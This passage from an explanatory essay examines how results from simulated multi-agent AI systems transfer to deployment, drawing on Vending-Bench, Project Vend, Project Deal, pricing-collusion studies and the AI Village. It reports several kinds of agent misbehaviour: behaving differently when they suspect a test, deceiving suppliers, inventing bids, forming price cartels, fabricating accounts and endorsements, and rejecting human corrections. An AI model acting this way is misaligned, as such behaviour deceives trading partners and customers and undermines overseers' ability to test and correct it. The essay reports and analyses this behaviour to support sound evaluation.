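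Part of this effect would occur with any agents. Simple programs that always offered their true value or cost would realise 100% of the gain in a call market but only 84% on average in bilateral bargaining, because random pairing misses some of the best matches. The agents averaged 88.6% and 56.4%, so about half of the 32-point gap between the two rules comes from the rules themselves, and the rest from how the models behaved under them. Gemini's 81% in bilateral bargaining is also better than it looks, since it is close to the most that any agent could expect there.

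The agents had to know the rules, so the wording of the prompts changed whenever the rules did. Each prompt named the type of market, and the instructions called it experimental, so a model may have drawn on what textbooks say about continuous double auctions. Describing each rule in several ways, without its usual name, would test this. The study also used only one set of values and costs.

Chupilkin concludes that researchers should report a result together with its rules of interaction and vary those rules as a standard check. The table supports this, since Gemini is the best trader of the four in call markets and the worst in continuous double auctions, so a researcher who used only one type of market would miss the difference. If the purchasing engineers find that their agents haggle well, they should report that finding with the model, who speaks first, how many offers each side may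 make and what each side can see.

### From a model's habits to a group's outcome

Some artefacts start inside the model. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain with four levels. A limitation of the language model, such as a tendency to agree, affects a single agent, so an artificial supplier gives in too easily. The agents then influence one another, as other suppliers match the lower price. Prices end up low across the whole market, which looks like the result of competition. A micro-to-macro validity gap arises when group outcomes look socially plausible but there is too little evidence that the same causes operate in the real system.

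They propose a diagnostic for each link. The first, a persona adherence score, measures whether agents play their assigned roles:

PAS = (1 − refusal rate) × (1 − rate of breaking character) × (adherence in the remaining responses)

A supplier agent that refuses 5% of requests, breaks character in 10% of cases and otherwise fits its role 80% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.68 for fidelity to its assigned role. Real suppliers may behave differently from that role.

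The second diagnostic, a homogenisation index, measures how much of the variety among agents disappears as they interact:

DHI(t) = 1 − Var(Xₜ) / Var(X₀)

Here X is a choice or attitude, such as the lowest price each supplier would accept. If the variance of X falls from 100 to 25, the index is 0.75. Repeated runs would not expose a drift towards the model's default opinion. If agents drift that way in every run, the runs agree with one another and the biased result looks reliable.

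For the last link, researchers replace the agents with a null model, a set of simple programs that do not interact and choose at random with the same frequencies as the agents. If the null model produces the same group outcome, the agents' conversations do not help explain it. Researchers need an equivalence test to show that the outcomes are the same, because a statistically insignificant difference could mean that there were too few runs. The test checks whether any difference lies within a margin fixed in advance.

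Taillandier and colleagues propose these diagnostics but have not measured them in a simulation. The programs in the null model should make choices at the frequencies seen in agents that decide alone. If discussion pushes every group from a 50% preference for one supplier to 95%, programs that choose that supplier 95% of the time will reproduce the outcome, and the discussion will seem to have had no effect.

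### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently because it has noticed that its environment is artificial. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), distinguishes two forms of awareness. An agent that thinks its environment is a simulation may take risks because nobody can be harmed, so the test overstates misbehaviour, while an agent that thinks it is being assessed may behave unusually well, so the test understates it. In a majority of runs, most models in the investigation considered whether internet services were simulated, and they often reached different conclusions at different points in the same run.

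Counting agents' remarks about being in a simulation or a test takes judgement, because an agent in a simulated office may write "the scenario" and mean Monday's workload. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated workplace, therefore separates three kinds of remark: talk about things inside the simulated world, remarks that the world is artificial (such as noticing that the clock moves only when the agent uses a tool), and suspicion of an evaluation.

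Current models are good at recognising tests when someone asks them to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. The set-up also affected the scores. Using one fixed set of questions for all models lowered some scores by up to 0.08, which is more than the 0.05 difference between the oldest and newest OpenAI models.

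Models mention being tested much less often when nobody asks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and at least 98.9% of traditional tests. Its reasoning during the tasks mentioned an alignment evaluation in 27% of runs in one group of scheming tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. These mentions give a lower limit on awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models it examined distinguish tests from real use in their internal processing, whatever they write.

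It is less clear whether awareness changes behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the dangerous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the other dangerous episodes. The episodes in which it suspected a test may have differed in other ways, for instance by containing more obvious dangers. Experiments that insert or remove thoughts about being tested are better evidence, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two with different results. Schoen and colleagues changed the rate of covert actions this way, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. It also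 mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

Agents in the purchasing team might spend more carefully because they suspect a test. Both teams would then overspend less than in real use, and the checker would seem less useful than it is. If the agents are careless because the money is artificial, the checker would seem more useful than it is.

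Builders can remove the cues that reveal a simulation. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents looking after the crew of a simulated habitat noticed equipment readings of zero, timestamps that counted from the start of the program, and placeholder names. The builders then ran the habitat for 24 hours before the agents arrived and used realistic equipment names. The agents stopped calling it a simulation in their reports, but this doesn't prove that they believed it was real.

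Another method is to replay real use. Williams and colleagues cut off real conversations after a user's message and had the model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the resulting conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Agents that use tools are harder to replay because files and websites have changed since. A second model therefore simulated the tools' responses, using the original record, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network access. With all of these aids, another model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Without them, it did so 11.6% of the time.

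A company that has never used a team of purchasing agents has no records to replay, but it can fill the simulation with past orders and supplier emails. If the agents still suspect a test, the engineers can run real tasks in the test environment to find out whether the tasks or the environment made them suspicious, as researchers did in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026).

### Six changes to try

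The engineers can look for artefacts by changing one feature at a time and measuring the checker's benefit again.

- Reword the prompts without changing their meaning, and divide the runs among several versions.
- Swap the model on which all the agents run.
- Mix models, for example by running the checker on a different one. Agents may behave differently in mixed company, as Emergence World's single mixed world suggested.
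- Change the order of turns, including which supplier's quote arrives first, in case agents favour the first offer.
- Hide the hypothesis. Ask a separate model to guess the experiment's purpose from the prompts, and rewrite them if it succeeds.
- Replace some agents with simple scripted ones, such as suppliers that send each quote once, with a number.

In the invented results below, each row has 1,000 runs per team. The company needs a reduction of at least five points to recover the cost of the checker.

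| Change | Overspending without checker | With checker | Reduction in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 8% | 10 (7 to 13) |
| Reworded prompts | 17% | 8% | 9 (6 to 12) |
| Another model | 22% | 11% | 11 (8 to 14) |
| Checker on a different model | 18% | 6% | 12 (9 to 15) |
| All agents act at once instead of in turn | 18% | 16% | 2 (−1 to 5) |
| Hidden hypothesis | 21% | 12% | 9 (6 to 12) |
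| Scripted suppliers with numbered quotes | 9% | 8% | 1 (−1 to 3) |

The benefit remains under four of the six changes. It disappears when agents act simultaneously, because the checker then compares each order with an outdated total. It also disappears when suppliers number their quotes, because few duplicates remain for the checker to stop. The results therefore support a narrower finding, that a checking agent reduces overspending by about ten points where it acts before the next order goes out and suppliers can repeat a quote without marking it as a repeat. Both failures support the explanation that the checker works by stopping duplicates.

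Which changes a finding survives matters more than the count of four out of six. A finding that survived five changes of wording but failed with every other model would be useless to a company that plans to upgrade its model. It also matters that the engineers compare the reductions with each other, because a significant benefit in one row and an insignificant one in another could differ only by chance. Here the reduction falls from ten points to two, and the interval for that eight-point difference is roughly 4 to 12, so chance is a poor explanation.

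Such comparisons need many runs. Detecting that a benefit has shrunk by five points takes about four times as many runs in total as detecting a five-point benefit, because it involves four groups instead of two and each must be twice as large. The engineers can save runs by choosing the wording, model and turn order at random for every run, so that each run contributes to every comparison. They can then also notice combinations that matter, such as a prompt that causes trouble with only one model.

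### When sensitivity is the useful result

A good objection to all this is that a deployment also has a particular prompt, model and rules, most of which the deployer chooses. A company that will use exactly the prompt it tested has little reason to care whether another prompt would have worked worse.

The original result of the telephone game was an artefact of the instruction to be accurate, so it isn't evidence that agents naturally pass on messages faithfully. But the rerun is useful to a company whose agents relay orders, because it shows that one line in the prompt keeps messages closer to the original, at least with GPT-3.5. Chupilkin likewise treats the effect of trading rules as a practical lesson for people who deploy agents. A company that runs an internal market among agents should consider sealed offers and a matching program before it pays for a better model.

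The objection holds for features that the deployer controls and will keep fixed. The purchasing company can make its agents act in turn, so turn order can become part of the design rule. But it can't make every supplier number its quotes, so it has to treat numbering as a condition to check. Model versions fall in between, because the company chooses the version but the provider may withdraw it.

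Results can also be too sensitive to a prompt's wording to be useful. If five prompts with the same meaning gave reductions between 1 and 15 points, the company could deploy the best one word for word, but part of its advantage would be luck, and any later edit might remove the rest. The company should at least test the chosen prompt again on new runs. The objection also doesn't apply to agents that behave well because they recognise a test, since the cues they rely on will be missing when the orders are real.

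## Measured differences between simulation and deployment

The fifth premise is that the conditions a result depends on also hold in the deployment. The purchasing engineers can look up how often the company's real budget updates, but not how much it matters that the suppliers in the simulation are artificial, or that nobody there loses money when an agent orders twice. To find that out, someone has to compare how agents behave under simulated and real conditions.

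Few studies compare simulation with deployment. Most concern customer service, small shops and pricing, and only the customer service studies change one thing at a time.

### Simulated customers and people

τ-bench, the customer-service test in which idle agents passed many airline tasks, normally uses a language model as the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the agent the same, running on GPT-4o, and changed the customer. They used the retail tasks, in which a customer wants to return or change an order.

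In the first comparison, over all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the simulated customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. With only three runs for each, the 95% interval for this nine-point difference is wide, roughly 1 to 17 points. Still, a company that compares two agents using published scores could mistake a difference between simulated customers for a difference between the agents.

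The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. Each person played the customer in four of 18 tasks. To choose the 18, the researchers had run every task five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks for each possible result, from no successes to five. The simulated success rate for the chosen tasks was therefore 50% on average. With people in the US it was 45.2%, which seems close, but larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. To prevent this, the researchers averaged the size of the errors:

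calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level. For the US participants, the error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

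Part of the first error probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks in the hardest group may have been easier than they looked. Repeating the simulation on those tasks would probably have produced a few successes. The sorting can't explain the fall from 60% to 39% on the moderate tasks, because repeated measurements tend to move towards the average, which was 68% for this agent over all the retail tasks. The evidence that simulated customers made moderate tasks look too easy is therefore stronger, although that group had only three tasks.

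The size of the error also varied between groups of users. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a gap that remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The calibration error was 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Among people aged 55 and over, the two groups' success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the study had only 22 AAVE speakers of that age. The rates for young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and differences between countries were not statistically significant. A deployer who lowers a simulated success rate by an average correction would still overestimate how well the agent serves some customers.

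The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the failures with people, and the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. Engineers who studied only the simulated failures would focus on the agent's mistakes in carrying out requests, although misunderstandings with customers cause more of the failures with people.

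However, the participants were also playing a role. A participant might misread instructions about an invented order, an error that a customer returning her own shoes might not make. The customer may also be more or less patient because her refund is real. People following instructions provide better evidence than simulated customers, but their results still don't come from a deployment.

### Sounding human and predicting the right result

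*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people, 31 simulated customers and all 165 of the benchmark's retail and airline tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 and succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models as customers, and reached 77.8% with some.

The researchers attribute the difference to simulated customers making the agent's job too easy. Simulated customers give all their details at once and rarely push back when the agent makes a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's messages, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's.

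The evidence is mixed on whether more lifelike simulated customers give more accurate success rates. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to imitate the people in their study. Some of its habits became more human, but on 50 tasks its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated customers to be less polite reduced the error for some of the groups that the simulation had represented worst. GPT-4o was unnaturally polite, yet it had the lowest calibration error of the simulators in the main results, at 0.096. When the researchers compared groups of people with one another, the error was 0.081, so GPT-4o was almost as accurate a guide to one group of people as another group would have been.

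Both studies tested a single agent interacting with people. They show that a simulated success rate can be wrong by more than ten percentage points, but not how often simulation ranks two designs in the wrong order. For most design rules, the ranking matters more than the exact rate. Simulation is most likely to misrank designs when one of them helps with something that simulated users rarely do, such as making vague requests.

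Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents' ranking stays the same. The purchasing engineers could do this by asking a few sales staff to answer the agents' requests for quotes and including the checker in half of the runs.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Vending-Bench, a test built by the company Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending-machine business over a long period, ordering stock and setting prices. Backlund and Petersson (2025), who introduced the test, reported that every model had some runs that went badly wrong. The agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on long digressions from which they rarely recovered. That version used a formula to calculate how much customers bought, so no customer could talk to the agent.

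Andon Labs and Anthropic then gave an agent a real shop. In the first phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small fridge and some baskets of goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the company's Slack, while Andon Labs staff restocked the shop. The shop lost money during this phase.

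Some of the agent's failures in deployment resembled those in the simulation. It invented a conversation with an employee who did not exist, told customers to send money to an account it had made up, and for a day claimed to be a person who would deliver goods in a blue blazer and red tie. Anthropic does not know what triggered this episode. A deployer who had read the Vending-Bench results would have expected a breakdown of this kind, but not these specific behaviors.

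The costliest failures occurred because customers could talk to the agent. Employees persuaded it to hand out discount codes and give away items, including a tungsten cube. It promised prices for other metal cubes without researching them and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. When one employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced the end of discount codes but was offering them again within days. A simulation can't reveal this weakness if a formula determines only whether customers buy, because those customers never ask the agent for anything.

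The agent also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online. The simulation could have revealed this failure if it had included such an offer.

The real shop was still partly artificial. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and the agent's email tool could not send real mail. The customers were AI company employees who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave, so we can't infer from it how often an ordinary shop would have these problems.

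### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a more successful phase, in which weeks with a loss became rare. The agent ran on newer models (first Sonnet 4.0, then Sonnet 4.5), could see what it had paid for each item, and had a web browser and a system for tracking customers. Anthropic also opened shops in New York and London.

Anthropic credits much of the improvement to a procedure that made the agent check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. That may be right, but the models, tools and instructions all changed in the same period, and the customers, who were employees, grew tired of asking for discounts. If the agent gave fewer discounts partly because fewer people asked, a company with new customers every day should expect less improvement. To measure what the procedure contributed, Anthropic would have had to run some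 shops with it and some without, or test it in a simulation whose customers ask for discounts.

The second phase also tried a manager, a coordination structure that many deployers will consider. A second agent, the "CEO", set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. The manager worked well by two measures, with discounts falling by about 80% and the number of free items by half.

Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each cost the shop the full price of a sale. The manager agent refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. One likely reason for this leniency is that both agents ran on the same model and shared its eagerness to please. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite the manager. The two agents also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic changed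 their instructions.

A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful. Anthropic thinks the clear division of work between it and the shopkeeper helped. This suggests that adding an agent with its own job is more likely to help than adding a supervisor with the same weaknesses, but the evidence comes from one business, and the two added agents differed in many ways.

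Some failures came from requests that a simulation's builders probably wouldn't script. An engineer proposed to fix the price of a large amount of onions for delivery in January, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee convinced the shopkeeper that a colleague had been elected as the actual chief executive. Builders can add such cases to a simulation afterwards to test whether a new version of the agents still makes the mistake, but they can't count on anticipating other unusual requests.

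More evidence may come from ordinary customers. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026) reports that the project grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

### Competing shops and the effect of training

Andon Labs also made the simulation harder. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500, has a simulated year to earn as much as it can, and is scored only on its final bank balance. The average balance over five runs was about $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Futurism, and $11,182 for Opus 5, according to TechFeed.

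In the multi-agent version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. One round is weak evidence of which of the first two is better. The agent that performs best alone does not always win in the Arena, so a deployer whose agents will face competitors has a reason to test them against competitors.

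The Arena showed misconduct as well as profits. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

Agents' misbehaviour varied between models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview used deception to win, while Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels than those models but also earned less. The likely cause is a change in training. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anthropic traced the misconduct to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the misconduct disappeared once Anthropic left out this training for Opus 4.8. However, Andon Labs still saw some price cartels with Opus 4.8.

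Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return of deceptive tactics after this improvement. For example, Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing quote. It was also the only model to start price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

These shifts cast doubt on any general statement about how agents behave in markets, even for models from one company. A company can rerun a simulation within days of a new model's release, while a real shop takes months to produce comparable evidence. Project Vend's shops had no rival agents to fix prices with, so their results are not evidence for or against the Arena's cartels.

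### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) put agents on both sides of real sales. Sixty-nine employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee had an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents posted offers and haggled on Slack for a week without consulting the employees. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

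Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two of the markets, all the agents ran on Opus 4.5. In the other two, each agent had an even chance of running on Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and the participants did not know which until they had completed a survey.

In the two markets that mixed Opus and Haiku agents, people whose agent was Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals each than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was only about $20. Agents in each market competed for the same goods, so these estimates are less certain than they would be from the same number of independent deals.

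The advantage of a better negotiating agent is relative to the other party's agent. If both the buyer and the seller switch from Haiku to Opus, their effects on the price almost cancel out, and it changes by about $0.23. A company may gain by buying a better agent, but the benefit shrinks when its trading partners buy one too. A simulation in which only the company's own agent improves would overstate the lasting benefit.

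Unlike invented buyers, the real participants could look at their agents' purchases. One found that his agent had bought a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. A simulation that scored the purchase against his stated interests would have counted it as a success.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is balanced, and people with Opus gave 4.05. Of 28 people who had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. The ranking is weak evidence either way, since statistical significance required at least 20 of the 28 to agree. The fairness ratings are more informative, and they suggest that a deployer who waits for complaints may never learn that its agents are getting poor prices.

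The bargaining instructions people gave their agents made no detectable difference. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic controlled for asking price.

Project Deal can't show whether agents behave differently when the outcome is real. The agents in all four markets worked from the same interviews, and the real market differed from the other all-Opus market only in what happened afterwards. The real market was also a friendly one, made up of volunteers from one office, with no company trying to exploit the agents.

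### From pricing simulations to petrol stations

Economists have followed one simulated failure into real markets. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs set prices against each other. Each program kept a table of how profitable it expected every price to be, usually chose the best one and sometimes tried another at random. The programs could not send messages, and nobody told them to cooperate. The researchers measured the result as

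profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit measure is 0 when sellers compete fully and 1 when they together earn as much as a monopolist would. The pricing programs typically reached 0.7 to 0.9. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This punishment is the best evidence that the programs had learned to collude, since a mere failure to learn to compete would not explain it.

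One objection to applying the simulation to real markets is that the pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Running 500,000 rounds would take almost five years for a seller that changes its price every five minutes and nearly 1,400 years for one that changes it daily. Demand and costs were also much steadier in the simulation than in a real market. A firm could train its program in a simulation beforehand, as Calvano and colleagues suggest, but the program would then compete against rivals it had not trained with.

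Language models remove much of the delay because they have already learned about prices and competition from text. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that agents running on GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Seemingly harmless changes to the instructions affected how high prices went, so the size of the effect in one simulation is a poor forecast for a market where every seller writes its own instructions. The market was still a simple model, like the one in which Anthropic's simulated sellers matched each other's prices.

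The field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which have to report their price changes to a public database. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals.

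In the 2020 version of their paper, profit margins rose by about 9% on average at adopting stations with local competitors, but did not rise at those without any. In areas with two stations, margins stayed the same when only one adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted.

These results support the simulations on an important point because they fit software that softens competition. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. The delay fits programs that need time to learn.

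We can't tell from the data how the software did this. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, as in the simulations, or their makers may have designed them to avoid price wars. Two stations with the same supplier might also have received similar price recommendations. Because stations chose whether to adopt the software, Assad and colleagues used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to separate the software's effect from local conditions. This method works only if the brand's decision did not affect local margins in some other way. The study concerns specialised software, so it is not evidence about how often language-model agents collude in real markets.

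Deployers can still use the result because the effect of a pricing agent depended on what a nearby competitor was using, which a test of one agent against fixed prices would miss.

### Unplanned contact and long observation

Anderson describes how, in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents that were supposed to work separately were in contact with one another. Their behaviour therefore could not count as independent evidence.

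Other differences between simulation and deployment take weeks to appear. AI Digest, a research initiative, runs the AI Village, a long-term project in which agents on different models share a group chat and use email, documents and the web. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the project as an outside observer. The Village began with four agents running two hours a day and has grown to 27 running eight hours a day. They pursue each goal, such as raising money for charity or opening an online shop, for one to three weeks. The Village has no control group, and its agents, tools and goals change over time.

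In one episode, the agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to non-profit organisations. Heifer International, a charity, sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as a sign of interest and repeated this in later messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that the charity used their tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

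How the agents store memories may explain this. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory, and it summarises the memory when it grows too long. A summary may keep a conclusion but drop the evidence for it or doubts about it. Other agents can then read the conclusion and build on it. A mistake would have little chance to grow this way in a one-hour test with a single summary.

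Corrections from people did not always help. The agents once spent a day looking for a document that did not exist, and when people told them so, they treated the correction as an attempt at deception. In a game where some agents were secretly saboteurs, the group voted out an agent that had suffered a technical failure. An administrator explained the failure the next day, but the agents let the vote stand, and one recorded the explanation as a false claim. A design rule that relies on a person to step in should therefore cover what happens if the agents don't accept the correction.

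Kozobarich argues that many of these failures arise from the group and would persist even if individual agents improved. Observation alone can't establish this, because a single agent might exaggerate an email just as much after enough summaries, and nobody ran one alongside the Village for comparison. A few memorable episodes from thousands of hours also aren't enough to estimate how often a deployer should expect such failures.

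In one possible experiment, researchers could give agents a polite rejection email, let them summarise their memories one, five or twenty times, and count how often the rejection turns into an endorsement. They could then compare a single agent with a group, and agents that must keep a link to the original email with agents that don't have to. Engineers building purchasing agents that will run for months and pass notes to one another might run the same test with a supplier's vague promise of a discount.

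### Measured and presumed differences

The table groups the differences by the evidence for them. A difference is "measured" if researchers have compared simulated and real conditions, "partly measured" if they have studied the factor indirectly or in only one of the two conditions, and "presumed" if there is reason to expect an effect but no one has made the comparison.

| Difference | Status | Evidence | Still unknown |
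|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Measured | Success rates with simulated customers and with people on the same tasks (Seshadri and colleagues; Zhou, Sun and colleagues) | Whether simulations rank designs correctly, and how customers with real orders differ from people playing a role |
| Tools | Partly measured | How often a model can tell simulated tool responses from real ones | How much real tools, with their delays and faults, change a team's results |
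| Duration | Partly measured | Changes over months inside simulations, and uncontrolled observation of the AI Village | Whether agents in deployment change in the same way and at the same speed |
| Partners and rivals | Partly measured | Prices between stronger and weaker agents in Project Deal; margins of petrol stations when one or both use pricing software | Whether agents that form cartels in Vending-Bench Arena would do so in a real market |
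| Stakes | Presumed | None that separates real losses from other changes; some agents recognise tests | Whether agents take more care, or less, when the money is real |

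## Deciding whether a finding carries over to a deployment

A simulation always differs from the deployment in some way, and many differences are harmless. The purchasing team's checker works just as well if the artificial suppliers have invented names, but not if the company's budget updates only overnight. The fifth premise concerns the conditions a result depends on, which the engineers have to identify before they can check whether the company meets them.

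### Supporting factors

Economists who run trials of aid programmes face the same problem. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, points out that they often fail to distinguish three claims: a programme works somewhere, it works in general, and it will work for us. A good trial can establish the first, but anyone who wants to use the programme in a new place needs evidence that the trial does not contain.

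Her main example is a nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, India, which taught mothers about feeding and supplied extra food for their children. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes. Bangladesh then ran a programme modelled on it. After six years, malnutrition was as common in areas with the programme as in areas without it, although carers had learned some of what it taught. Families often gave a child the programme's food instead of the child's usual share, which went to someone else. Many mothers also had little say over meals, because men did the shopping and, in some households, the mother-in-law was in charge.

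Cartwright writes the outcome for each case as

Y = a + bX + W

Here X is the measure taken, W is the contribution of other causes, and b is how much X contributes in that case. The value of b depends on supporting factors, which are the conditions the measure needs in order to work. For a mother who does not decide what her child eats, b may be zero. A trial estimates the average of b over its participants, and that average will be the same elsewhere only if each combination of supporting factors is as common there as in the trial. Cartwright expects this to be rare. She adds that it is better to look for the combinations in which the measure does the most good than to copy the trial's mix.

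The engineers know two of the checker's supporting factors from their search for artefacts: the agents act in turn, and suppliers can repeat a quote without marking it as a repeat. They can find others by following the mechanism step by step. The checker has to see an up-to-date total and be able to stop an order. The company can supply some of these factors itself, for instance by making the budget update after every order, and can look for the others in its own systems and email.

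The same name can refer to different things in different settings. The project's food was extra food in Tamil Nadu, but in Bangladesh it often was not. In the simulation, "approval" means that no order leaves without the checker's consent, while at the company it may mean a note added to the file after the order has gone. The company could then install a checking agent with an approval step and still lack what made the checker work in the simulation.

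A finding that has held in many other settings may still not carry over to a deployment. Cartwright (2011) notes that one good experiment on the charge of an electron is enough for all electrons, while many causal connections depend on complex local interactions. If ten research groups find that checkers reduce overspending, but the checker sees the current total in all ten simulations, their results are a poor guide for a company whose checker sees a day-old total.

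### Reweighting results by type of case

Sometimes engineers know that an effect depends on the type of case, and that the deployment will have a different mix of types. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a formula for this situation. In their example, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can average the age-specific results from Los Angeles, weighted by the ages of people in New York:

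P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z), summed over all values of z

Here y is the outcome, z is the type of case (age, in this example), and do(x) means that someone sets x, such as a treatment, for every case. The star marks the new population. For a deployer, the formula becomes

deployment failure rate = sum over types of (simulated failure rate for that type × its share of the deployment's cases)

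Suppose that design A fails on 2% of simple orders and 20% of complex ones, while design B fails on 6% of both.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 80% simple | 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6% | 6% |
| Deployment, 30% simple | 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.6% | 6% |

The simulation correctly predicts how both designs perform on each type of order, but the company would still choose the wrong one. Design A is better only when more than 78% of orders are simple, so the engineers only need to know whether the company's share is above that. If they sort 200 past orders and find that 30% are simple, the 95% interval is 24% to 36%, well below 78%, so the other design is better.

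Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. If the simulation had 1,000 independent orders per design, 200 of them complex, the 5.6% for design A has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The 14.6% has a margin of error of about 3.9 points, because it depends mostly on the 200 complex orders. Engineers who know the deployment's mix in advance should simulate more of the cases that will be common there.

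The calculation is valid only on these assumptions:

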